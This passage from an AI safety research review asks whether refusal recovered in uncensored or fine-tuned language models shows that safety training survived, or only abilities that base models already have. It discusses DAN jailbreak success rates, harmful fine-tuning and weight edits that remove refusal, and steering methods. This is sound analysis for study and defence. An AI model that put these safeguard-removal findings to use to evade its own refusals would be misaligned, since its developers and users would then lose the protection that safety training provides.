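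The more interesting case is *Turning the Spell Around*, whose "uncensored" models come from the Dolphin series. Its edit, called Rank-One Safety Injection, starts from a difference-in-means direction ŝ, computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and scaled to length one. It changes every weight matrix W that writes into the model's running activations:

W' = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ.

Here α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x the output becomes

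W'x = Wx + α (w̄ᵀx) ŝ.

The quantity w̄ᵀx is the average of the numbers in the old output Wx, so it doesn't measure how far the model has already moved along ŝ. The formula adds ŝ whether or not the old output has a component along it, although the paper describes the method as amplifying the models' own latent safety direction. The weight edit of Chhabra and colleagues, by contrast, can only enlarge an existing component.

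The researchers could not extract a useful direction from the Dolphin models in the usual way because the models showed so little sign of refusal. They therefore put a safety prompt before the instructions when computing ŝ and removed it for testing. They also tried computing ŝ without the prompt. The table gives the paper's "harm refusal" rate on 550 harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

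| Model | Before the edit | Edited, direction computed with a safety prompt | Edited, direction computed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin3.0-Llama3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Dolphin3.0-Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Dolphin3.0-Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Compliance with 512 harmless instructions stayed at or above 99.4% throughout. Taken at face value, the edit with a safety prompt gives selective gains of 22 to 36 points. Llama Guard classifies responses as safe or unsafe, not as refusals, so some of the "refusals" may be harmless evasions. Even so, this is the clearest selectivity of any experiment described here.

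Whether this is a case of recovered safety depends on where the Dolphin models came from. A developer can make an uncensored model by training an aligned one to comply, which produces an eroded model, or by instruction-tuning a base model on data with the refusals filtered out. A model made the second way never had safety training to lose and would be close to a matched twin. *Turning the Spell Around* describes safety mechanisms that were "previously removed", which presupposes that the models were once aligned. The model names give only a family and a size, so they fit either route. Until someone confirms the starting checkpoints, the result can't be counted as either recovered or imposed refusal. If they were base models, "reinstating" would be the wrong word, and the experiment would be a striking demonstration that refusal can be imposed selectively and with almost no side effects.

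The same doubt applies to an inference the paper draws from its last column. Without the safety prompt, the edit made three of the models less safe but raised the safety score of Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B by 23 points. The researchers suggest that uncensoring had not completely erased that model's safety signal. But the base model Llama-3.1-8B, as described above, yields a working refusal vector from its own activations, so a signal left over from pretraining would explain the exception just as well.

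Jailbreak results also cast doubt on whether the edit restores what safety training provides. The edited Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B refused every direct harmful request, and the paper calls it fully re-aligned. But role-play jailbreaks known as DAN ("do anything now") still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3% before the edit. The same attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Meta's unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whether the edit recovered refusal or added it, the result was much less robust to these jailbreaks than the aligned model's refusal.

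### What this does to a steered recovery

The probability calculation used earlier needed f, the share of never-aligned models that recover under the intervention. The 2024 group's three models give a first, crude estimate. If every value of f seemed equally likely beforehand, then seeing refusal of harmful requests rise in three models out of three gives an expected value of

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%.

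At that rate, as calculated before, recovery raises the probability of retained safety only to 53%. If we count Falcon3-7B-Base as a failure, since the vector had little effect on it, the rate is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 67% and the probability rises to 57%. Four models not chosen at random are a poor sample, and Qwen and Gemma may have been trained on some safety material. Still, we learn very little about an eroded model's safety training just from seeing that adding a vector made it refuse more harmful requests.

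Recovering refusal of harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones could be more informative. The steered base models refused harmless requests too, whereas some repaired models barely do. However, no base-model experiment measures refusal of both kinds of request across a range of steering strengths and reports the best separation. Base models may not do badly on such a test, since they already showed the 45-point gap between harmful and harmless requests without steering. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, the unsteered base models of Llama, Gemma and Qwen refused only 6.0%, 0.4% and 17.2% of harmless requests written to look harmful, though a model that seldom refuses anything will also have a low refusal rate on these requests.

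The finance model of Chhabra and colleagues descends from Gemma-2-9B-IT, and so from Gemma 2 9B, one of the base models that the 2024 group made refuse by adding a vector from the chat version. That result would undercut any inference from Chhabra and colleagues' recovery to retained safety if they had also merely added a vector. But they used a weight edit that barely raises refusal of harmless requests. Because the base-model experiment used plain addition, we can't infer from it what the edit would do to Gemma 2 9B. The obvious control is to make the same edit, with the same direction, in the base model.

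The result of steering a base model would depend partly on how often the model already refuses. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base checkpoints and found refusal rates of 97.5% for Qwen, 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral. Steering could raise Qwen's rate by at most 2.5 points, so Qwen would look like a control that does not recover. The opposite problem arises with an eroded model that refuses 10% or 20% of harmful requests, fewer than many base models do. Its fine-tuning has apparently removed more refusal than safety training added, or has taught it to comply, and the steering vector has to overcome that as well. In a base model the vector has no such training to overcome, so steering may look more powerful than it would in a fair comparison, a problem that a matched twin would avoid.

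In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's vector made the base model refuse but had almost no effect on the instruct model, which refused readily under its own vector. A further test would be to add each vector separately to a version of the instruct model whose refusals have been eroded by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has returned the model to something like its pretrained state, the base vector should work again. If only the instruct model's vector works, the eroded model still shares a property with the instruct model that the base model is known to lack, so some effect of the later training has survived. That effect need not come from safety training, since the instruct model also learned to follow instructions, and the SFT model, which refused 99% of harmful requests, still responded to the base vector.

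## Do safety prompts and refusal openings make base models refuse?

Refusal openings stop base models from giving most of their harmful answers. In the main experiment, two base models gave harmful answers to most harmful requests, but did so at most 16% of the time when their answers had to start with words such as "I cannot". Safety prompts have less predictable effects. One base model refused every harmful request after a short description of a polite assistant, while a safety prompt hardly changed another model's behavior.

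### Five openings

Qi and colleagues tested the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and the aligned chat models that their developers built from them. For each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse, they began the answer with one of five openings and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Llama-2-7B, aligned | Gemma-7B, base | Gemma-7B, aligned |
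|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Without a refusal opening, the gap between the base and aligned models is 68.6 points for Llama and 83.3 for Gemma. The longest opening narrows it to 2.1 points for Llama and 1.0 for Gemma, so this measure would then barely distinguish a model that had safety training from one that never did.

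Llama's base model still gave harmful answers to 5.4% of 330 requests, or about 18, when its responses began with "I cannot fulfill", compared with none from the aligned model. Qi and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the effect in an early version of the paper, where they wrote that this opening is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. The introduction of the conference version omits that sentence.

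The shorter openings leave a larger gap, probably because an answer that begins "I apologize" can still go on to help. A short opening is therefore better for testing an eroded model, because it leaves more room to see a difference from the base model.

Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge harm rather than refusal, so a base model that wrote nonsense after "I cannot" would have counted as safe. In *ALIGNBEAM*, the base model Llama-3.1-8B used a refusal phrase in 16.9% of its answers to 687 harmful requests, but a harm judge rated 51.7% of the answers safe. *ALIGNBEAM* attributes the difference to incoherent and repetitive text. Counting such text as safe could also inflate the apparent effect of a refusal opening, though Qi and colleagues' results do not show by how much.

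### Why a refusal follows from its first words

We can split the probability of refusing a request x according to how the answer begins:

P(refusal | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(refusal | x, s),

where the sum runs over all possible openings s. When an experimenter writes the opening, the first factor no longer matters. The model contributes only the second, the probability of completing a refusal that has already begun.

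Next-token prediction alone should make this second factor large, even if the model has learned nothing about harm, because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model begins a refusal 10% of the time and completes 95% of the refusals it begins. An aligned model begins one 97% of the time and completes 99%, and an eroded model begins one 5% of the time and completes 95%. If we ignore refusals that begin in some other way, the base, aligned and eroded models refuse 9.5%, 96% and 4.8% of harmful requests. When the opening of a refusal is written for them, they refuse 95%, 99% and 95%. The opening therefore raises the base model's refusal rate almost as much as the eroded model's.

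Safety training seems to act mostly on the first factor. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers on HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues also compared the predictions of aligned and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers, and found that they differed much more at the first few tokens than later. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat for six steps on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at the start of the answer.

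If that pattern holds generally, a refusal opening supplies what safety training added and fine-tuning removed. The recovery then depends on an ability that neither safety training nor fine-tuning changed much.

The token comparison supports this only indirectly, because it was made on harmful answers, not refusals. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison on the aligned model's answers to 1,000 requests, 200 of them harmful. The base Llama-2-7B also ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens the two models most often disagreed on included "sorry" and "cannot", and they disagreed less as the answer went on. Most of the answers were ordinary helpful ones, so this too is only suggestive evidence about refusals.

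### Harmless requests

Qi and colleagues did not try their openings on harmless requests, so selective gain cannot be calculated from their results. *ALIGNBEAM* includes harmless requests in the baseline tests for its own method. The researchers gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B either a safety prompt or the opening "I cannot comply with that request because", and counted the answers that contained a refusal phrase.

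| Requests | No intervention | Safety prompt | Refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 harmful | 17.5% | 15.6% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench (standard), 167 harmful | 15.0% | 10.2% | 82.0% |
| Sorry-Bench, 440 harmful | 10.9% | 15.2% | 63.0% |
| JailbreakBench, 100 harmless | 10.0% | 10.0% | 29.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, 855 harmless but suspicious-looking | 11.0% | 14.7% | 23.7% |

The refusal opening gives a selective gain of 61.2 points, which is the 80.2-point gain on AdvBench minus the 19.0-point gain on the harmless JailbreakBench requests. At face value, a base model forced to start every answer with a refusal abandons that refusal for most harmless requests and keeps it for nearly all harmful ones.

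The scoring probably exaggerates this. The opening contains "I cannot", which is on the list of refusal phrases, so the count must have excluded the opening (otherwise every rate in the last column would be 100%). The list also includes "illegal" and "harmful", so an answer that continues "because it is illegal" counts as a refusal, while one that continues "because the recipe is secret" doesn't, even though it is just as clearly a refusal. Reasons that mention illegality or harm naturally follow harmful requests, so the rule will tend to miss refusals of harmless ones.

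The base model may also not have produced these answers alone. The paper lists a variant of its own method, which blends in a small aligned model's predictions, in the settings for the refusal-opening test. If it was switched on, those predictions influenced the answers.

Another test in the same paper replaced the small aligned helper model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with its base version. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 94.4% with the aligned helper and 17.5% with no helper. The researchers credit the remaining gain to their judging model, which picks the safest of three answers. But when they kept the judge and let an aligned helper influence only the choice of first token, refusal reached 30.4%. Much of the rise to 69.4% may therefore have come from words that the base helper suggested. The judge was aligned, so this is not a clean never-aligned control,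 but it suggests that a base model can also supply a refusal's opening words.

### A polite assistant

The most striking result with a prompt comes from an informal comment on *base llms refuse too*, the post that reported the 2024 steering experiments. In it, one of the researchers described a quick test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with only "User" and "Assistant" labels around the request, and 100% when Vicuna's description of a helpful, polite assistant was added in front.

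That description never mentions safety, harm or refusing, and read literally it asks for compliance. It presumably made the text look more like a conversation with an assistant, in which a refusal is a likely continuation. Another commenter found this unsurprising because assistants commonly refuse instructions, especially harmful ones. In a further comment, someone guessed that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman", which would be easy to test. It is puzzling, though, that someone who searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's could not find any.

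This evidence is weak. The comment covers one model and one description, and it gives no refusal rate for harmless requests. Many of the refusals were incompetent, and with the plain labels the model often produced nonsense. Still, the comment does show that text without any safety content can greatly change a base model's refusal rate.

The safety prompt in *ALIGNBEAM* had no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal fell from 16.9% to 14.3% over AdvBench and HarmBench together, but that is a difference of about 18 requests out of 687, which could easily be chance, and refusal on Sorry-Bench rose by 4.3 points. "No clear effect" would be a fairer description of these results than the paper's "actively counterproductive".

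The format of the text may partly explain why the two models responded so differently. *ALIGNBEAM* gave base models requests in a question-and-answer format, which suggests a quiz or a web page, whereas the description given to Pythia set up a conversation with an assistant. Format can't be the whole explanation, because with the same question-and-answer labels and no safety prompt, Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests and Llama-3.1-8B refused only 17.5%.

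### Prompts with worked examples

A prompt can also show a base model how an assistant behaves. Lin and colleagues did this in 2023 with URIAL, a method that places a description of the assistant and a few sample exchanges before each request. The standard version has three exchanges and is 671 words long.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reproduces a version of the prompt, which forbids toxic, dangerous and illegal content, among other things, and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics. In one sample exchange, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money. The assistant sympathises, says "I cannot assist with that request" and suggests going to the authorities if there has been a crime. The prompt therefore gives the base model a complete refusal to imitate as well as a rule to follow.

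Lin and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests and GPT-4 rate the helpfulness of answers to 800 ordinary ones, both on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Llama-2-7B | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base, request only | 1.57 | 3.05 |
| Base, plain sample answers | 1.97 | 3.32 |
| Base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.29 | 4.22 |
| Base, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.97 | 4.08 |
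| Chat model | 5.00 | 4.10 |

Plain sample answers barely improved safety, so showing the base model what an answer looks like isn't enough. With eight examples, including five additions, one of which was about safety, the base model came within 0.03 of the chat model.

The prompt may not need to include an example refusal. Llama-2-70B, a larger base model, still had a safety score of 4.88 when its prompt was cut down to the description and one harmless example answer about renewable energy, compared with 1.50 for the request alone.

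These are average ratings, not refusal rates, and an answer can be safe without refusing. However, URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the chat model's, and the score would have dropped if URIAL had made the model refuse many harmless requests. This is indirect, but it is the best evidence here that a prompt can make a base model refuse selectively. An eroded model that refuses only harmful requests under a detailed safety prompt may be doing no more than a base model could do with the same prompt.

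### How much of the refusal each intervention supplies

To refuse selectively, a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, begin a refusal and then complete it. Refusal openings, safety prompts and steering vectors perform different parts of this process for the model.

| Intervention | What the experimenter supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal opening | The first words, for every request | Complete the refusal, or drop it if the request is harmless |
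| Detailed safety prompt | A rule, and sometimes a refusal to imitate | Recognise which requests the rule covers, then begin and complete the refusal |
| Description of an assistant | A role | Make refusal part of the role, without being told to |
| Refusal vector, plainly added | The same push inside the model for every request | Turn the push into a refusal in words |

Safety prompts and refusal openings can overlap. The safety prompt in *Turning the Spell Around* lists kinds of harmful request, instructs the model to refuse them, and requires every refusal to begin with "I am sorry" or "I can't". The experimenter therefore supplies the opening words here too, although the model still has to determine when to use them.

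An eroded model that completes a refusal after being given its opening shows only that it can continue a refusal, which every base model tested could also do. If we count the Llama-2, Gemma and Llama-3.1 base models as three recoveries out of three, the estimate used for steering again gives a false-positive rate of 80%, and recovery again raises the probability of retained safety from 50% to only 53%. Guo and colleagues reduced compliance to 2.1% with a fixed phrase, which is no more impressive than the base models' results in the first table, though the benchmarks differ.

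*ALIGNBEAM* found that DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model tuned for mathematics, would begin a refusal under the paper's method but then give the harmful answer. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning that favours compliance however the response begins. If they are right, instruction tuning can weaken the pretrained tendency to complete refusals, and a matched twin might recover less often than a base model. The 80% could then be too high a baseline for an eroded chat model, and that model's recovery would be somewhat stronger evidence.

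If a model recovers refusal under a safety prompt, this shows that it can act on the prompt. The more explicit the prompt is, the less the recovery shows about earlier training. A bare description of an assistant would be a more demanding test than a page of rules, but Pythia's response means that even this test needs a control. Safety prompts also have no single false-positive rate, because the result depends heavily on the wording, the format and the model.

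Steering vectors supply no words, so a steered model that refuses fluently has composed the refusal itself. Steering therefore seems to give better evidence than safety prompts or refusal openings that the ability to refuse is stored in the weights. But base models also have this ability, as their response to vectors from their own activations showed, and a vector from an aligned model can add information from outside the steered model.

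An intervention that supplies less text is not automatically a better test of retained safety. The steering vectors contained no text and made most of the steered base models refuse, while an explicit safety prompt barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's behavior. A more sensitive comparison would lengthen the refusal opening in steps, for instance from "I" to "I cannot" to "I cannot fulfill", and record how much each model needs before it refuses. If the eroded model reliably needs less than a matched never-aligned model, some of its safety training has probably survived.

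## Does a refusal signal inside the model prove that safety training survived?

A refusal signal inside an eroded model doesn't prove that safety training survived, because base models, which never had safety training, carry a similar signal. Researchers who argue that safety was retained often cite activation measurements, which look like more direct evidence than a model's answers. These measurements need to be compared with a base model's, just as the answers do.

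### The refusal direction in base models

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training creates the refusal direction or takes over something that pretraining had already built. They ran four chat models and the corresponding base models on 128 harmful and harmless instructions. They then compared each activation at the last token with the chat model's refusal direction, using *cosine similarity*. For an activation h and a direction r, this is

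cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|),

where h · r is the sum of the products of matching entries and |h| is the length of h. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The lengths of h and r make no difference.

The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base models and the chat models. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal. Their claim that base models do not refuse harmful requests is too strong, since the three base models in the 2024 steering experiments refused 48% of such requests without steering. But base models generally refuse much less than chat models, so a similar internal signal can accompany very different behaviour.

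The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Its refusal direction was r = (4, −1), and the later layers produced a refusal whenever the first number of an activation exceeded 3.5. The average harmless activation, (1, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.08 with r, while the eroded model's activation on a harmful request, (2, 2), has a similarity of 0.51. Cosine similarity clearly separates the two, but the model complies in both cases because neither first number exceeds 3.5. An activation of (4, 4) also has a similarity of 0.51, but it leads to a refusal. To predict what the model will do, we need to know how the later layers use the signal, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

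The signal may also reflect only what the requests are about. The base models in the appendix received only the instruction and a line break, with no assistant in the text who might refuse, and still separated the instructions.

The appendix's result is compatible with *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, even though that paper found that the refusal directions of the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B are dissimilar. Suppose the chat model's direction is (1, 0), and the base model's own difference between harmful and harmless requests is (1, 3). The base model's harmful activations lie one unit further along the chat model's direction than its harmless ones, so the two groups separate, even though the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.32. A researcher who finds the aligned model's direction in an eroded model should therefore also compute the eroded model's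 own direction and check whether it is closer to the aligned model's or the base model's.

### Features that drift during chat training

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors *features*, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Python programming.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time. The autoencoders also described the activations of the matching chat models, with a loss of only 7–8%. But on tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, the overlap between their sets of active features was between 0.1 and 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers use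 the term *feature drift* to mean that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and adds few new ones.

They then listed the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B whose activity rose most from harmless to harmful instructions, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the features on each list into the best approximation of the chat model's refusal direction, and tested both approximations in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. With the base model's list, removing the approximation cut safe answers only to about 70%, and adding it kept refusals of harmless requests below 5%.

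The features that control refusal in this chat model therefore come from the base model's dictionary, but most are not among those that respond most to harmful instructions in the base model. Chat training seems to have connected these features to harmful instructions.

It is unclear how much of refusal this explains. The approximation from the chat model's list has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the full refusal direction, so it accounts for only about 26% of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The dictionary came from the base model, so it had no entries for features that chat training created, and such features could make up some of the remaining 74%. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a method that learns one dictionary for both models. It lists several refusal-related features as specific to the chat model, including one for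 harmful content in the user's message. Chat training may well repurpose some features and add others.

*Feature Drift* also intervened only in the chat model. The base model's list of features failed there, which shows that those features don't drive refusal in the chat model, but they may still drive refusal in the base model.

### The link from recognising harm to refusing

Base models can distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and steering their activations can make them refuse. Even without steering, they refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so there is already some link between recognising harm and refusing. Safety training may mainly strengthen this link, since chat models refuse harmful requests far more reliably.

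A toy model, invented for illustration, shows why this matters for claims of retained safety. Let m be the strength of the harm signal, with m = 1 for a harmful request and m = 0.1 for a harmless one. Let w be the strength of the link, and c any push from steering. The model refuses if

w m + c > 1.

Without steering, an aligned model with w = 2 refuses the harmful request, because 2 × 1 exceeds 1, while a base model with w = 0.6 complies. Suppose fine-tuning then returns the aligned model's link to 0.6, erasing all the strength that safety training added. This eroded model also complies. Steering with c = 0.5 gives 1.1 on the harmful request and 0.56 on the harmless one, so both the eroded model and the base model now refuse the first and answer the second. An intact harm signal m and perfectly selective recovery can therefore occur even when none of the added strength survives. A researcher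 needs to show that w is still higher in the eroded model than it would have been without safety training.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal judgement of harmfulness. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on this judgement, so the judgement alone did not keep them safe. If it comes from pretraining, as the base-model results suggest, its survival is not evidence about safety training.

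Recognising harm and refusing may also involve different layers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which layers affect refusal. In nearly all the models it had safety-trained, even the first layer had an effect. The researchers take this as a sign that concepts of harm date from pretraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, they suggest that early layers recognise harm and that layers from the sixteenth onward carry out the refusal. The evidence about pretraining is indirect because they tested safety-trained models, but it suggests that a harm signal in an eroded model's early layers is weak evidence that safety training survived.

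At least one study found that fine-tuning changes the harm signal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4° from its position in the aligned model (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). With the paper's defence, which acts during fine-tuning, the direction turned by 20.4°. The smaller angle means that the defended model stayed closer to the aligned one, but we can't tell how much safety training survived without knowing the angle for the base model. If that angle is also about 54°, the undefended model may have lost everything that safety training contributed to this direction, but if it is 90°, much of that contribution could remain.

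### Refusal that returns by another route

Refusal can also return without the mechanism that originally produced it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, a weight edit against refusal lowered the average refusal rate of five aligned models on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset then raised it to 61%. Fine-tuning should have undone the edit if it restored the original mechanism, but no run reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, and the weights regained less than 2% of their lost strength along the edited direction. Across 20 runs, which also covered an edit for shorter answers, recovery in behaviour did not correlate significantly with recovery in the weights.

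They conclude that the models bypassed the edit. They didn't identify the new route or find out whether it reused existing parts of the model. They also didn't steer along the old direction again after fine-tuning, which would have tested whether that direction still controlled refusal.

This result makes internal evidence harder to interpret. An eroded model may contain traces of its original refusal mechanism and still produce its recovered refusals by other means. Finding the original mechanism disabled also doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to refuse, or lost every effect of safety training.

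The models may have learned the new route to refusal from the fine-tuning data, about 0.1% of which was refusals. They still had most of their safety training to build on, but they also had what they learned in pretraining. Training base models on the same data would be a useful control. If they also reached a refusal rate of about 61%, there would be no need to credit the recovery to earlier safety training. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the data included harmful prompts but no written refusals, and the edited models' refusal rate rose only to 7%. This hints that the written refusals caused much of the recovery, although the researchers caution against comparing the two experiments because the datasets and settings differ.

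### Different kinds of refusal

Even a mechanism that clearly controls refusal may not be specific to safety. Models also decline because they lack knowledge or have been told to decline. LLaMA 1 often claimed incompetence when steered. If these refusals had the same internal basis as safety refusals, almost any refusal signal in an eroded model could come from these other kinds of refusal.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds partly share a basis. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt called for a knowledge-based refusal, such as a question about a fictional person, and another called for a safety-based refusal, such as a request for a real person's private details. The other two were answerable versions of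 these prompts. The matching makes differences in topic or wording less likely to explain the results than they are for most refusal directions.

In three chat models and three further-trained versions of them, the researchers computed one direction for safety refusals and one for knowledge refusals. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. But while a classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the last layers, where the shared component favoured words such as "sorry", and the difference between the directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

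So a general refusal signal in an eroded model's middle layers is poor evidence of retained safety, because refusals for lack of knowledge also produce much of it. The safety-specific component in the last layers is more informative. But the study included only chat models, so we don't know how strong that component is in a base model.

Refusal on instruction seems to overlap less with safety refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A single direction was enough to induce refusal of harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful ones. When a prompt told the models to refuse every request, removing the safety directions did little to stop them. Even five directions computed specifically for this instructed refusal did not control it reliably. Removing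 them had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent.

Part of this contrast may come from the method, because the researchers computed the safety directions from requests alone but the general ones from requests together with complete answers. The more useful result is therefore that the safety directions failed to suppress general refusal. This suggests that a model can refuse under a sweeping instruction without relying much on the mechanism that safety training uses. If a model with eroded safety training refuses under such a prompt, it may just be following instructions, and its internal activity might show this even if its answer doesn't.

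### Measurements that could tell an eroded model from a base model

An internal measurement can reveal retained safety only if the aligned model and the base model give different readings. Suppose a measurement gives A for the aligned model, B for the base model and X for the eroded model. A rough estimate of the share of the difference that remains is

(X − B) / (A − B).

In the toy model, the link strength was 2 in the aligned model and 0.6 in the base model. If an eroded model has a link strength of 0.9, the share that survived is (0.9 − 0.6) / (2 − 0.6), or 21%. Someone without the base model's reading might compare 0.9 with 2 and conclude that 45% had survived. If the aligned and base readings are nearly equal, as they are for the separation of harmful and harmless requests in the appendix by Arditi and colleagues, the formula divides by almost zero and can't show how much survived.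 A matched twin is a better control than the base model where one is available, because with the base model the share includes whatever instruction tuning contributed.

The strength of the link between harmfulness and refusal should be measurable. A researcher could steer each model along its harmfulness direction on harmless requests and record how much this raises the probability that the model begins a refusal. If the increase is larger in the eroded model than in its matched twin, some of the link has probably survived. Steering along the refusal direction would not test the link, because it would add the refusal signal directly rather than show whether harmfulness triggers it.

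For refusals recovered with a safety prompt, removing the refusal direction is a promising test of whether safety training survived. In the two aligned models Wang and colleagues studied, removal suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when a prompt told the models to refuse them. Removal also almost stopped the Qwen and Gemma base models from refusing, but it barely affected the two Llama base models. If an eroded Llama model's prompted refusals disappear on removal, it behaves more like an aligned model than like these Llama base models. The same result in a Qwen or Gemma model would be weak evidence, because their base models respond similarly. A Llama model that keeps refusing is also hard to classify, because removal had only a modest effect on the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B. The test doesn't work for refusals recovered by plain steering, because removing the direction would largely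 cancel the vector the researcher had added.

Researchers could also compare which features respond most to harmful instructions in each model. The base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B shared only five of their top 64, so these lists can distinguish the two models well. If an eroded version's list largely matches the chat model's, the eroded version has kept something that the base model lacks. But if the matched twin's list also does, instruction tuning is the more likely source.

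Finally, a researcher can add a refusal vector at increasing strengths and compare the strength at which each model begins to refuse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) points out that if a model doesn't respond to an older vector, either such steering no longer works or the model's refusal direction may have rotated. Computing a new direction for each model helps to separate these explanations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado similarly run separate tests of whether a fine-tuned model's direction still resembles the original and whether the model's own direction still controls refusal. Base models should be given both tests too, because some of them also have their own direction that controls refusal.

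## How strong are published claims that safety was hidden, not removed?

Published claims of hidden safety are weaker than they sound because none of the main studies planned a never-aligned control. Two of them tested a model that probably never had safety training but counted it as a case of hidden safety. The best evidence that some safety training survives comes from comparing models that had received different amounts of it.

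### Reasoning models with "masked" safety

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* makes the claim most directly. Its main examples include R1-7B and R1-8B, two smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, its model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This kind of training is called *distillation*. R1-7B is built on a Qwen model from Alibaba, and R1-8B is built on a Llama model from Meta.

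The researchers first tried three safety prompts. ICD adds a sample refusal to the prompt, PAT adds text optimised to prevent harmful answers, and Self-Remind adds an instruction to answer responsibly. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Model and benchmark | No prompt | ICD | PAT | Self-Remind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, JailbreakBench | 33% | 17% | 19% | 27% |
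| R1-8B, AdvBench | 29% | 1% | 21% | 13% |
| R1-7B, JailbreakBench | 45% | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| R1-7B, AdvBench | 29% | 1% | 11% | 17% |

They conclude that reasoning training did not remove the models' safety mechanisms. But the largest drops came from the prompt that gives the model a refusal to imitate, and the URIAL experiments showed that such a prompt also makes a base model much safer. The prompts also lowered accuracy on school math problems by 5 to 13 points, so they did more than reactivate safety.

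A second experiment removed neurons that the models use for reasoning. The researchers scored each neuron on a dataset by

S = |W| · ‖X‖₂,

which is the size of its weights times the size of the inputs they receive. They took the top 40% of neurons on reasoning problems, left out any that were also in the top 30% on a safety dataset built from AdvBench, and removed the rest. Both models became clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. The researchers infer that reasoning had been masking safety.

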